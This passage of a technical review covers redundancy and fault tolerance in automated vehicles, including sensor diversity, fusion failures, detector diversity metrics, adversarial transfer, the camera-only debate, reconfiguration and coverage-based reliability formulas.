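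For a car manufacturer, language models mainly reduce the cost of coding, which was the most expensive part of the second version in Kanoun's study. Somebody still has to write a correct specification and test each version and the voter. But a manufacturer could generate many versions, test them and keep only a set that fail on different inputs. This would search for negative covariance more directly than hoping that separate teams or models make different mistakes, though it can only account for failures that the tests reveal.

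## Diversity among sensors and learned perception models

Two programs can back each other up only if they fail on different inputs. In a car those inputs come from sensors, so engineers can vary the sensor as well as the program that reads it. A car might compare readings from a camera and a radar, or run two different neural networks on the same image.

### Four sources of diversity

| What differs | A shared cause this can remove | Shared causes that remain |
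|---|---|---|
| Sensor physics | Darkness, which affects cameras but not lidar or radar | Heavy snow, dirt, a common clock, calibration or power supply |
| Training data | Situations missing from one set of recordings | Common labeling rules, common pretraining, the same sensor |
| Model architecture | Errors typical of one network design | The same training data, labels and sensor |
| Algorithm type (learned or classical) | Any gap in the training data | The same sensor data and calibration, or a wrong definition of an obstacle |

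Sensors on the same car can share faults even if they work on different physical principles. Possenti and colleagues list faults that can affect cameras, lidar and radar, including rain, ice, dust, mud on the protective covers, vibration that shifts a sensor's mounting, wrong timestamps and a crashed communication interface. A lidar that has turned by half a degree places an object 60 meters away about half a meter to the side. Its data may then not line up with the camera's, even though both sensors measure correctly.

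Networks trained on separate recordings can miss the same objects if people labeled both sets by the same rules. If the rules omit people lying on the road, neither network learns to detect them. Many networks also start from the same pretrained model and may inherit its weaknesses. A classical detector like the one in Perception Simplex avoids these problems because it is not trained on examples, but it uses the same lidar data as the network it checks.

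### Cameras, lidar and radar in difficult conditions

| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | Detects little outside the reach of lamps | Works normally, using its own laser light | Works normally |
| Glare | Loses contrast or whole areas of the picture | Works, though strong sunlight can add noise | Works normally |
| Rain | Drops on the lens hide parts of the scene | Shorter range and fewer points; wet roads can reflect the beam away | Mostly works, but water on the cover weakens the signal |
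| Fog | Contrast drops sharply | Droplets scatter the light, which shortens the range and adds false points | Mostly works |
| Spoofing | False or altered images can add or hide objects | False points and reflections can add or hide objects | False radio signals can add objects |

*Weather-Robust Scene Semantics with Vision-Aligned 4D Radar* (2026) compared camera and radar perception across weather conditions using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed and false detections. The camera scored 0.04 in fog and 0.07 in light snow, and more than 90% of the objects it reported did not exist. Radar stayed above 0.44 in all conditions, although the training data excluded fog and light snow.

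A detector that combines radar and lidar can still lose accuracy in severe weather. Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *RAF*, tested a lidar-radar detector on real recordings. On a 0-to-100 scale of how accurately it located cars, it scored 77 in normal weather and 54 in heavy snow. Different traffic in the recordings may explain part of the gap, but both sensors also receive fewer reflections in severe weather.

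Some ordinary driving conditions resemble attacks. *MirrorGuard* (2026), a study of mirror attacks on lidar, notes that glass facades and wet roads also reflect laser beams. Distinguishing these harmless reflections from deliberate ones is still an open problem.

### Early and late fusion

Fusion means combining data from several sensors. In early fusion, the system combines the raw data, or features calculated from them, before detecting objects. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and the system merges the resulting lists of objects.

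Early fusion can combine weak evidence from different sensors. A few lidar points and a blurred shape in the camera image may together be enough to identify a pedestrian, even if neither is enough alone. Late fusion discards such evidence if neither detector reports an object, but it keeps the channels separate for longer, so the system can compare their outputs and ignore a bad one.

Suppose a truck is 60 meters ahead. The camera and radar both report 60 meters, but a faulty lidar reports 40. If the system takes the median, it still gets 60 meters because two of the three readings are correct.

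Many systems instead calculate a weighted average, in which each weight is one divided by the square of the sensor's typical error. If the typical errors are 2 meters for the camera, 0.5 for the radar and 0.1 for the lidar, the weights are 0.25, 4 and 100. The combined distance is then

(0.25 × 60 + 4 × 60 + 100 × 40) / 104.25 ≈ 40.8 meters

The faulty lidar almost completely determines the result because the system still assumes it is the most precise sensor. To avoid this, the system must reduce the lidar's weight once its data stops fitting the other sensors' data.

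Majority voting can fail in fog. The camera and lidar may both miss a pedestrian whom the radar detects, and the vote would then discard the only correct detection. Accepting any object that one sensor reports would keep the pedestrian, but also every false radar detection. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes a similar problem at night, when a system that requires the camera to confirm every lidar detection may dismiss a real obstacle as a phantom. The rule for settling disagreements therefore has to depend on which sensors can be expected to work in the current conditions.

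### How bad data can make a fused detector worse

A damaged sensor can do more harm than a missing one, because its data keeps arriving in the expected format. In *Repair Before You Fuse*, Thai, Ly and colleagues (2026) tested a camera-lidar detector that scored about 86 out of 100 for detecting cars in clean data. Its score fell to 35 in simulated snow, 42 in rain and 45 in fog. They then trained small modules to correct each sensor's features just before the detector used them. This raised the scores to 55, 62 and 60, still far below the clean-data score.

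Park and colleagues asked whether adding a camera to an existing lidar-radar detector would help. They sorted the recordings by whether snow, rain or fog covered the camera image. The table gives the scores for one of their two detectors.

| Camera image | Lidar and radar only | With camera | With camera, unreliable areas suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 68.8 | 69.8 | 72.2 |
| Partly covered | 73.0 | 68.8 | 74.5 |
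| Fully covered | 38.8 | 25.4 | 38.4 |

Ordinary fusion with the camera cut the score by a third when the image was fully covered. In the other detector, the camera raised the score more in clear conditions, from 77.0 to 81.5, and lowered it less when covered, from 59.0 to 55.6.

The method in the last column estimates how reliable each part of the image is and gives less weight to the unreliable parts. It learns this during training by comparing camera features with lidar-radar features at the same place. Performance got worse when the researchers removed this comparison and had the program learn the reliability values only from its detection results. Because the method treats lidar and radar as the reference, it does not protect against a fault in either of them.

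Other designs switch between fused and single-sensor data. *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) passes on one sensor's data unfused when the other's is missing or corrupted, while *SARFusion* (2026) chooses between camera, lidar and combined data for each possible object. In *Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026), a program that estimates each sensor's reliability lost 1.2 percentage points when a sensor failed, compared with about 5 for a strong conventional design.

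Losing a sensor reduces performance even when the system handles the loss well. *MambaFusion* (2026) trained its detector with missing sensors. The detector kept 85% of its usual detection score after losing all camera data but only 67% after losing lidar, because cameras estimate distance less accurately. A car's degraded mode should therefore depend on which sensor it has lost.

### Measuring agreement object by object

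Several learned detectors can also process the same camera image. To choose a good combination, engineers need to know whether the detectors miss the same objects. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) points out that earlier measures are too coarse for this because they count a whole image as wrong if the detector makes any error in it.

Suppose an image shows a person, a bicycle and a dog. Both detectors find the person, only one finds the bicycle and neither finds the dog. Each detector has made at least one error, so the older measures put combined coverage and agreement at zero. If each object is counted separately, two of the three are found by at least one detector, and one is found by both.

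Nagao and Machida turn these counts into two metrics:

Cov_OD = 1 − average of |E₁ ∩ … ∩ E_N| / |O|

Cer_OD = 1 − average of |E₁ ∪ … ∪ E_N| / |O|

Here E₁ is the set of errors that detector 1 makes on an image, including missed objects and false detections, and N is the number of detectors. O contains all the real objects in the image and all the false detections. ∩ gives the set of errors that every detector makes, ∪ gives the set of errors that at least one makes, and the vertical bars give the size of a set. The average is over all images.

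In the example, object coverage (Cov_OD) is 2/3 and object certainty (Cer_OD) is 1/3. Object coverage (distinct from the coverage of failures defined earlier) is the best result achievable by combining the detectors. Object certainty is the share that is right whichever detector the system relies on. A large gap between the two values means the detectors make different errors and the method of combining them matters a lot.

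A detector that produces many false alarms the other detector doesn't share can make a combination look better, because these false alarms raise object coverage. If one detector in the example also reports a pedestrian who isn't there, O grows to four items. The other detector is right not to report the pedestrian, so object coverage rises from 0.67 to 0.75.

### Results for two and three detectors

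Nagao and Machida collected 2,000 images from each of five cameras in the CARLA driving simulator. They tested all 21 pairs and all 35 groups of three from a set of seven detectors on images from the center camera. The table also gives the mean average precision for a system that keeps every object any detector reports. This standard score ranges from 0 to 1 and reflects both missed and false detections.

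| Detectors | Object coverage | Object certainty | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n alone | 0.806 | 0.806 | 0.522 |
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n | 0.855 | 0.768 | 0.509 |
| RT-DETR and RetinaNet | 0.918 | 0.731 | 0.591 |
| FCOS and SSD | 0.929 | 0.678 | 0.551 |
| YOLOv5n, YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n | 0.869 | 0.733 | 0.487 |
| YOLOv8n, RetinaNet and FCOS | 0.939 | 0.707 | 0.593 |
| RT-DETR, FCOS and SSD | 0.947 | 0.641 | 0.556 |

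Combinations of different architectures generally had higher object coverage than combinations from the YOLO family, whose members tend to make the same errors. But SSD and YOLOv5n, which come from different families, had the lowest coverage of any pair, at 0.842.

The pair with the highest coverage, FCOS and SSD, had lower combined precision than FCOS alone, which scored 0.570. RetinaNet, the best single detector, scored 0.588, and the best pair and the best group of three each improved on it by less than 0.01. No group of three matched RetinaNet when the system kept only objects that at least two of the three detectors reported. With a majority vote, a group of four detectors reached 0.609.

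One proposed rule is to add a third detector that has low object certainty with both existing ones. When the existing detectors are FCOS and SSD, the rule selects RT-DETR, which raised coverage to 0.947, compared with 0.941 for YOLOv11n. The difference is small, and the rule could select a poor detector because certainty also falls when a detector is inaccurate. A manufacturer could require a minimum accuracy from each detector before applying the rule.

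Adding a different detector increased object coverage more than adding another camera. Running YOLOv8n on images from five cameras, spaced 30 centimeters apart, gave a coverage of 0.903, while two different detectors on one camera achieved 0.904. The test was somewhat biased against the extra cameras, since the researchers measured coverage only for objects visible from the center one. However, a leaf over the center camera would have disabled all seven detectors.

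These results come from one simulated town and three simple ways of combining detections, so they are more useful for showing how to compare detectors than for deciding which ones to put in a car.

### Earlier experiments with corrupted images

Rosales, Munoz and Paulitsch (2023), in *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity*, had already found that combining models is less straightforward than it looks. They tested networks that name the main object in a picture, first on normal pictures and then on ones with lines drawn across them.

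Architecture mattered more than size. The accuracy of ResNet152, a convolutional network with 60 million parameters, fell from 78% to 40%, while that of a transformer less than half as large fell from 81% to 55%. Convolutional networks build up their interpretation of an image from small neighboring areas, whereas transformers can relate distant parts of the image to one another. This difference may explain the result, but the experiment did not establish that it does.

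The researchers then formed all 364 possible groups of three from 14 models. With majority voting, most groups were less accurate than their best member. Averaging the models' numerical scores worked better, probably because a confident correct model can outweigh two less confident wrong ones.

Groups whose members often disagreed gained less from being combined. Models may disagree because they have different strengths or because one of them is often wrong. For corrupted images, the members' average accuracy was a better predictor of the benefit of combining them than either of the study's diversity measures. The networks only classified images, so the results may not apply to detecting objects on a road.

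### Attacks that transfer between models

An adversarial input is one that someone has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. Such an input often misleads other models too, including ones the attacker has never had access to. Models that learn the same task from similar data tend to rely on similar image features, so a change that disrupts those features can affect all of them.

The best recent measurements come from deepfake detectors, not from cars. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) trained 60 detectors, one for each combination of six network designs, two kinds of pretraining and five sets of training images. They then used two attack methods to alter pictures to mislead each detector, and tested the altered pictures on the other 59.

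With one method, success was 22 percentage points higher when both detectors had the same architecture. With the other, it was 21 points higher when they shared pretraining and 19 points higher when they shared training data. Using different architectures is therefore not enough if both detectors start from the same pretrained model.

On average, an altered picture misled another detector 7% of the time with the first method and 20% with the second. But an attacker may have many models to practice on. When the researchers counted the best result for each picture across both methods, the success rate rose to 64%, even after they excluded every model with the target's design or its full set of training images. The 64% figure is an upper limit, because a real attacker wouldn't know in advance which altered picture would work. It still suggests that the averages greatly overstate how well diversity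 protects against a determined attacker.

Protecting each model separately can make the models more likely to fail together. A common defense is adversarial training, in which a model is trained on altered inputs. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found almost no similarity between the sensitive image areas of ordinary classifiers, but consistent similarity among adversarially trained ones, where attacks also transferred more easily. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) explains that these models learn to rely on the same meaningful parts of an image. A manufacturer that hardens two detectors in the same way should therefore check again whether they fail together.

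### One cause that affects cameras and lidar together

Combining a camera with lidar protects against an attack on one of them, but a single physical object can affect both. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested fusion programs from open-source driving systems on an object they had designed to mislead both kinds of perception. The programs failed to detect it in over 90% of cases.

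A perception system can also detect an object that isn't there. *The Next Frontier in AV Security* (2026) reports a test in which an early-fusion program accepted a nonexistent pedestrian as real when it appeared in both the camera and lidar data. The researchers altered the data in software, so the test doesn't show how easily an attacker could do this on the road.

In both cases, fusion depended on the assumption that two sensors would not be wrong about the same thing at once. Adding radar should make it harder to deceive all the sensors consistently, because the object would also have to produce a convincing radio reflection. Checking for consistency over time could provide further evidence.

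### The dispute over camera-only driving

Tesla relies on cameras alone for automated driving, while Waymo combines cameras, lidar and radar. Tesla started removing radar from its cars in 2021. According to Electrek (2025), Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, argued in August 2025 that "lidar and radar reduce safety due to sensor contention." He then asked, as quoted by Stocktwits, "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?"

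Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said in early 2026 that cameras already capture enough information and that the remaining difficulty is extracting it, according to Finviz. Musk often points out that people drive with their eyes, not with lasers.

Cost is the other main objection. Contrary Research cites a 2024 estimate of $400 for the sensors on a Tesla and $12,700 for those on a fifth-generation Waymo. Additional sensors also have to be calibrated, cleaned and synchronized, and they require more computing. In Park and colleagues' tests, adding a camera slowed one detector from about 9.8 to 7 images a second.

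Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, answered these arguments in a talk covered by Electrek's *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla’s camera-only self-driving falls short* (2026). He accepts that cameras may be enough to match human drivers or assist them. But he said that for a car that must be much safer than a person, weak sensing produces "a safety curve that flattens out way too early." His examples included a dust storm in which the camera recorded almost nothing while lidar clearly detected a pedestrian, and a Waymo that drove itself back to its depot after a tree branch got stuck on a sensor.

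Dolgov also said that each generation of Waymo's hardware has been much cheaper than the last. Traders Union's *Waymo vs Tesla* reports that the next generation will have 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, and that Waymo sets the required level of safety first and then works to reduce the cost. According to Stocktwits, Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, thinks a camera-only car with superhuman safety will be very difficult in the near term but may be possible eventually. All of these people have a commercial interest in the outcome, including Khosrowshahi, because Uber's partners use lidar and radar.

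Musk's concern about conflicts between sensors is valid. In Park and colleagues' experiment, a covered camera made a lidar-radar detector much worse. But the same experiment shows that a system can avoid nearly all of that harm by estimating when a sensor is unreliable. Removing the other sensors doesn't correct the camera's errors, and it eliminates the disagreement that can indicate something is wrong.

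Better AI can recover more information from a dim or noisy image, so Elluswamy's argument may be right for many ordinary situations. But it can't detect a pedestrian who is missing from the image because mud covered the lens. A camera-only car can slow down or refuse to drive when its cameras work poorly. This could make it safe enough, but the car would be available less often, and it would need other cameras that work well enough to guide it to a stop.

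Waymo's approach doesn't provide fully separate channels either. Dolgov said that the sensors are "not backups to each other," because the software combines their data into one view of the surroundings. A fault in that software could therefore affect the processing of data from all the sensors at once. Sensor diversity protects against blind spots in the data, but protecting against errors in the shared software requires a second perception program.

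### Why crash rates cannot settle the dispute

Electrek reports that Waymo's cars had 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same 220 million driverless miles. It also reports that Tesla's robotaxis crash at about three times the rate of human drivers, even with a person on board to monitor them. These figures are good evidence about Waymo's overall safety and raise concern about Tesla's, but they don't isolate the effect of lidar and radar.

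Besides their sensors, the two services differ in software, amount of driving experience, location, speed and type of human supervision. A safety monitor may prevent some crashes, which makes a system look safer than it would be alone. A crash rate that includes minor bumps also can't be compared with one that covers only serious injuries.

Tesla's driverless record is also short. By August 2026 its cars had covered about 380,000 miles with nobody supervising them, roughly the distance Waymo's fleet drives in a day. Even if a fleet had no serious crashes over that distance, its true serious-crash rate could still be as high as about one per 127,000 miles, at 95% confidence.

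A better test would compare camera-only and multi-sensor systems on the same roads, in the same weather and with the same rules for human supervision. Each system would need software developed for its own sensors. Switching off the lidar in a Waymo would be unfair to the camera-only approach, because Waymo's software relies on lidar data. Even with separate software, the result would partly depend on which team had written the better program.

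## Reconfiguring the system while it runs: gains and added risks

Spare sensors, computers and programs protect a car only if it can switch to them in time. Reconfiguration means changing which parts of a system do which jobs while it is running. A car can switch to another controller, move a program to another computer, or redistribute steering and braking among the actuators that still work. Any of these changes can go wrong, so a car with more backup components is not always more reliable.

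### Choosing among several backup controllers

A basic Simplex system has one backup controller, which takes over when waiting any longer might leave it unable to rescue the vehicle. With several backups, the main controller can keep driving as long as at least one of them could still rescue the vehicle. In October 2026, Jäger and colleagues published tests of this design on a wheeled robot that had to stay within 1 meter of its path.

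They compared 24 settings of a simple path-following controller and kept two as backups, one that drives at 1 meter per second and one at 1.5. For each backup, they divided the possible path curvatures into narrow ranges and calculated, for each range, the positions and headings from which the backup could bring the robot back without breaking the 1-meter limit. The calculation took about 100 minutes per setting on a laptop.

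While driving, the robot repeats these steps 20 times a second:

1. It predicts where the main controller's command will take it.
2. It estimates how sharply the path will curve during a possible recovery.
3. For each backup, it looks up the stored regions for those curvatures and keeps only the states that all of them contain.
4. If the predicted state is inside this combined region for at least one backup, the main controller continues. Otherwise, the last backup that qualified takes over.

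During a recovery, the robot can switch to a faster backup once that backup's region contains the predicted state. The main controller resumes when the robot is close to the path again.

The combined region only has to allow for the bends ahead, so it is larger than one that must allow for every possible bend. In 1,000 simulated runs per setup, the researchers reversed the main controller's turning commands for three seconds, and the robot always stayed within 1 meter of the path. When a backup took over, the robot was on average 0.41 meters off the path with the slower backup alone and 0.44 meters with both backups, so the second backup gave the main controller only slightly more freedom.

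The real robot did worse than the simulated one because its wheels slip and its motors respond with a delay. The researchers injected faults while the robot drove around three circular paths. The table gives its largest distance from the path.

| How far ahead the robot predicted | Slower backup only | Faster backup only | Both backups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 11.44 m | 9.46 m | 10.82 m |
| 0.25 s | 1.69 m | 2.31 m | 1.96 m |
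| 0.5 s | 0.94 m | 0.94 m | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 0.57 m | 0.68 m | 0.58 m |

When predicting half a second ahead, the robot broke the 1-meter limit in 3 of 43 interventions with both backups and in none of 86 with a single backup. Three violations are not many, but they happened when the robot switched directly to the faster backup during a recovery, so the second backup probably introduced a new way to fail. Predicting 0.75 seconds ahead prevented the violations but also makes the backups intervene earlier.

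The next test used a neural network as the main controller on an urban route, with a prediction horizon of 0.6 seconds. In three runs, the robot strayed at most 0.41 meters and needed about one brief intervention per run. The switching software took 0.03 milliseconds per decision on average and 4.1 milliseconds at most, within the 50 milliseconds available.

The mathematical guarantee applies only to the simplified model of the robot. The paper determines a sufficient prediction time by experiment, and a different surface or a heavier load might require a longer one. It proposes including wheel slip and motor delays in the advance calculation.

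### Moving a function to another computer

If a computer fails, its programs have to run on another one. *Resilience through Automated Adaptive Configuration for Distribution and Replication* (Stoller, Jayasankar and Liu, 2025) shows how to do this for a model of a self-driving system. The model has two small computers with four processor cores each, and a laptop that normally runs none of the driving software. Perception needs two cores, while localization, planning, control and the vehicle interface (which connects the driving software to the vehicle) need one each.

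| | First computer | Second computer | Laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the failure | Control, vehicle interface, perception (active copy) | Planning, localization, perception (standby copy) | None |
| After the first computer fails | None | Vehicle interface, localization, perception (active copy) | Planning, control |

Both small computers are full before the failure, so the second must stop its planning program to make room for the vehicle interface. The laptop then starts its own versions of planning and control, and the standby copy of perception becomes active. Perception needs a standby copy because it keeps a record of the objects it is tracking, which a newly started copy would lack. The other programs can start afresh. In another version of the model, a smartphone replaces the control program by telling a person how to drive the planned path.

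Reconfiguration can reduce the number of copies of a program that a system needs. Suppose a program must survive the failure of any two of three computers. Without reconfiguration, all three must run a copy. If the system can replace a lost copy before the next failure, two copies are enough.

The method finds starting arrangements that can survive every permitted sequence of failures, and it works out the response to each failure in advance. This guarantee assumes that the system detects every crash and that the network keeps working. Stoller and colleagues left detailed timing, including the changeover delay, for later work.

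### Redistributing control among the remaining actuators

If one of a car's four brakes fails, the other three can brake harder while the steering counteracts the pull to one side. The car has to identify the failed brake, set its available force to zero in the control software, and recalculate the commands for the other actuators. This works only if those actuators have enough force to spare.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rotor-Failure-Aware Quadrotors Flight in Unknown Environments*, tested this approach on a four-rotor drone. When one rotor stops, the opposite one has to slow almost to a stop to keep the drone from tipping. The other two then carry nearly all the weight. Because both turn in the same direction, the drone starts to spin the other way.

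The drone's software compares each motor's measured speed with the commanded speed and treats the motor as failed if the ratio drops to 0.2 or below. It then sets that motor's thrust limit to zero and stops controlling which way the drone faces, so that the other rotors can control its height, tilt and position. The route planner also lowers the maximum acceleration.

In one flight test, a researcher struck a propeller of the hovering drone with a wooden stick, which stopped the motor. The software detected the failure within 27 milliseconds. The drone fell from 1 meter to 0.45 meters, then climbed back to 1 meter while spinning nearly twice a second. Almost all the height loss came after detection, while the drone was regaining its balance, because even in free fall it would have dropped less than 4 millimeters in 27 milliseconds.

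With one rotor failed, the drone also flew through a forest at 0.8 meters per second, passing through gaps less than a meter wide. It used a lidar with an all-round view, and plates on its landing gear slowed its spin. Zhou and colleagues have not solved the loss of two rotors, and strong wind can make control worse. A car has less freedom because, unlike this drone, it cannot give up control of the direction it faces.

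### Coverage and the value of a second unit

Let *c* be a system's coverage, its chance of successfully switching around a failure. Suppose a car has two active computers and needs only one. Each works for the whole trip with probability *r*, and they fail independently. Both work with probability r². Exactly one fails with probability 2r(1 − r), and the system survives a fraction c of those failures. Its reliability is

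R = r² + 2cr(1 − r)

The second computer helps only if R is greater than r. Dividing both sides by r gives r + 2c(1 − r) > 1, which holds only if c exceeds 0.5. If c is 0.4 and r is 0.99, the pair fails on 1.2% of trips, compared with 1% for a single computer.

With more units, each one can work, fail in a way the system handles, or fail in a way it does not. The probabilities are r, c(1 − r) and (1 − c)(1 − r). The system survives if there are no unhandled failures and at least one unit works:

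R = (r + c(1 − r))ⁿ − (c(1 − r))ⁿ

The first term is the probability that none of the n units has an unhandled failure. The second removes the cases in which the system handled every failure but has no working units left. The table gives the probability of system failure for r = 0.99.

| Coverage | One unit | Two units | Three units | Four units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1% | 0.11% | 0.15% | 0.20% |
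| 0.99 | 1% | 0.030% | 0.030% | 0.040% |
| 0.999 | 1% | 0.012% | 0.003% | 0.004% |
| 1 | 1% | 0.01% | 0.0001% | 0.000001% |

With a coverage of 0.95, adding the third unit makes the system more likely to fail. Each unit has a 0.05% chance of an unhandled failure, which adds up to 0.10% for two units. The chance that both fail in ways the system can handle is about 0.009%. A third unit removes nearly all of that 0.009% but adds another 0.05% chance of an unhandled failure.

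An unhandled failure might be a steering computer that sends false commands which the car obeys, or a short circuit that disables a shared network. Each additional computer is another possible source of such failures. Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Optimal redundancies of parallel–series systems in irrelevancy coverage model* that these failures can bring down a system that still has working spares. With imperfect coverage, extra units can therefore make the system less reliable, whereas under the beta-factor model they only stop helping.

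The best number of units depends on how the system detects a failed one. For systems that need at least a set number of working units, *Achievable Limits on the Reliability of k-out-of-n:G Systems* (2008) finds that two units are best when each unit has its own coverage, and four when the system relies mainly on voting. These figures hold for a wide range of realistic values, but in the table, three units are best when coverage is 0.999.

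Voting needs a majority of healthy units, so it can benefit from extra ones. *Software Tool Combining Fault Masking with User-Defined Recovery Strategies* (2014) calculates that adding one spare to a voting group of three can improve reliability considerably, even with imperfect coverage.

For a car with two computers, better fault detection may improve reliability more than adding a third computer. Raising fault-detection coverage from 0.95 to 0.99 reduces the pair's probability of failure from 0.11% to 0.03%, whereas adding a computer without improving coverage raises the probability of failure to 0.15%.

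### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats switching as instantaneous. *System Reliability Engineering in the Age of Industry 4.0* (2024) defines reconfiguration time as the time needed to detect a fault and switch control to a standby unit. A hot standby, which is already running, can take over sooner than a computer that first has to start. If a car is traveling at 30 meters per second and its wheels stay straight on a bend with a radius of 1,000 meters, it drifts outward 0.11 meters in half a second and 0.45 meters in one second. After one second it is also moving outward at 0.9 meters per second, which the backup has to correct.

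The handover itself can disturb the vehicle. Two healthy controllers may command different steering angles, for example because each has built up its own correction for a crosswind, and switching abruptly between them would jerk the car sideways. The standby controller can avoid this by constantly adjusting its stored values to match the active controller, but it may then copy a fault. Gradually blending the two commands is smoother but leaves the faulty controller in partial control for longer. Jäger and colleagues add that blended commands can cancel each other out.

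The formula also leaves out false switches. In one of Jäger and colleagues' tests, the robot replanned its path, the estimated curvature jumped, and a backup took over for one control period even though nothing was wrong. Estimating the curvature from more points on the path would filter out noise, but the robot might then underestimate a sharp bend. Bansal and colleagues describe Neural Simplex, an earlier design that reduces needless switches by letting the backup send limited information to the main controller.

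Waiting to see whether a fault disappears also has risks. Dugan and Trivedi (1989), in *Coverage Modeling for Dependability Analysis of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, modeled permanent, intermittent and brief errors and found that trying to recover a unit after an error, instead of immediately taking it out of service, can make the whole system less reliable. For example, a unit with a lasting fault can do more damage during the attempt.

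An idle spare may have failed by the time the car needs it. *Reliability Considerations for the Operation of Large Accelerator User Facilities* (2016) concludes that operators must regularly check that every inactive spare works fully. If a spare lasts 10,000 hours on average and a test always reveals a failure, testing it every 1,000 hours leaves it out of order about 5% of the time. Testing it every ten hours reduces this to 0.05%. The test has to exercise the whole function, since a standby steering computer may pass a self-test even if its connection to the steering motor is broken.

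Finally, engineers have to verify the configurations and the switches between them. If each of n components can be on or off, there are up to 2ⁿ combinations, which is 1,024 for ten components and more than a million for twenty. In Stoller and colleagues' model, the number of relevant configurations grew from 256 with two small computers to 224,720 with five.

Many of these configurations differ only in which computer runs a program that can easily restart elsewhere. Stoller and colleagues treated such configurations as equivalent, which reduced the 224,720 configurations to 720 groups. The full analysis took about 23 minutes on a laptop. The model contained only five main functions and one type of failure, a computer crash. A real car would also need tests of timing, sensor faults and partial failures.

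### Prepared configurations or open-ended adaptation

Engineers can prepare a fixed set of configurations, or they can let the vehicle adjust its own controller until it behaves acceptably again. With a fixed set, they can test each configuration and each switch between them, and a regulator can examine the behavior the car will later show on the road. *Enhancing Automotive User Experience with Dynamic Service Orchestration for Software Defined Vehicles* (2024) calculates configurations outside the vehicle and downloads them beforehand, partly because safety certification requires predictable states.

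A response prepared in advance can still depend on the details of the failure. *Fault-Geometry-Aware Control Allocation for Emergency Quadrotor Landing under Single-Motor Loss of Effectiveness* (2026) compared several ways of sharing control among a simulated drone's motors, then set a fixed rule for choosing among them based on which motor has weakened.

A prepared set may not include the damage that occurs. For example, a collision could bend a car's suspension, making the car pull left by an amount nobody anticipated. An adaptive controller could measure the difference between the intended and actual motion and adjust its commands without identifying the damage.

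*Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) describes NASA's 2006 test of this kind of adaptation on a modified F-15 fighter. The researchers used software to freeze the left stabilator, one of the two movable horizontal tail surfaces that provide most of the aircraft's pitch and roll control. A command to raise or lower the nose then produced only half the intended pitching force and made the aircraft roll. A neural network adjusted the controls whenever the error exceeded a threshold.

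Two pilots flew in formation with another aircraft. The adaptation generally improved the pitch response, and in one test it reduced the unwanted roll by about 30%. But in two of one pilot's three tests with adaptation, the aircraft tended to oscillate in roll as the pilot tried to correct it.

Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the problem to one of the network's adjustments, which fed roll information into the pitch control. They calculated that another adjustment could have restored a normal roll response. The network did not make that adjustment because the roll errors stayed below the threshold for responding, even during the oscillation. Engineers had set this threshold to keep the network from constantly reacting to small errors, so it could be lowered only so far.

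The pilots also adapted. With a failure and no neural network, one pilot first rated the aircraft's handling 6 and 5 for two parts of the task, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). The pilot later rated both parts 3 with the same failure and still no network. This left less for the network to improve. A driverless car has no pilot who could learn to compensate. That strengthens the case for adaptation, but it also means nobody is there to correct the adaptive system's mistakes.

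Open-ended adaptation is hard to certify because the final controller depends on what happened during the trip. NASA tested three positions of a frozen stabilator that should have affected the aircraft's response to small commands in nearly the same way, but an oscillation appeared with only two of them. Tests done before the trip are therefore of little use for predicting how the controller will behave after it has adapted.

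Limits on adaptation reduce this uncertainty but can prevent a useful correction. NASA limited the network's adjustments and used separate safety monitors. One adjustment to the pitch control reached its limit, and the researchers thought a higher limit might have improved the response further.

For steering and braking in a car, a prepared set of responses is usually better than adaptation, because the response has to work only until the car stops. Adaptation within tested limits could help with damage that matches none of the prepared cases. The argument for adaptation is stronger for an aircraft, which may have to keep flying for much longer.

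### Provoking a switch into a weaker mode

An attacker may provoke a switch to a weaker mode, such as the limited safety controller in *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018), to make a second attack easier. For example, someone could shine a laser at a car's lidar until the car switches to cameras and radar, then fool the cameras with a projected image that the car can no longer check against lidar data. The weaker mode therefore has to be safe against an attacker who is still nearby.

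A short delay makes it harder to trigger a switch. If a monitor checks ten times a second and raises a false alarm once in 1,000 checks, it causes a false switch about every 100 seconds. Requiring three alarms in a row reduces this to about once in three years of continuous driving, provided the errors are independent. This delays the switch by 0.2 seconds, in which a car moving at 30 meters per second travels 6 meters. An attacker can still trigger the switch by keeping up the disturbance for three checks, and a fault that could make the car swerve may not allow any delay.

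Hysteresis prevents an attacker from making the car switch rapidly between modes, but it can keep the car in the weaker mode for longer. If the car waits for 60 seconds of good lidar data before using the lidar again, a brief disturbance every 50 seconds will stop it from using the lidar.

Authentication protects the messages that trigger a switch. The sender adds a code calculated with a secret key, and a counter that prevents an attacker from replaying an old message. The receiver ignores a message such as "lidar failed, change mode" if the code or counter is wrong. This stops forged messages on the car's internal network, but it does not stop an attacker who has taken over a computer that holds the key. It also does not help against the laser, because the lidar really is blinded and the message reporting it is authentic.

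## Four fail-operational architectures compared

A complete vehicle has to combine monitors, backup channels and switching rules in one design. These designs differ most in whether the car stops promptly after a first failure or carries on with fewer working parts. *The Safety Shell* (2023), which surveys existing methods and proposes a new design, found no widely accepted architecture that both ensures safety and keeps automated driving available as much as possible.

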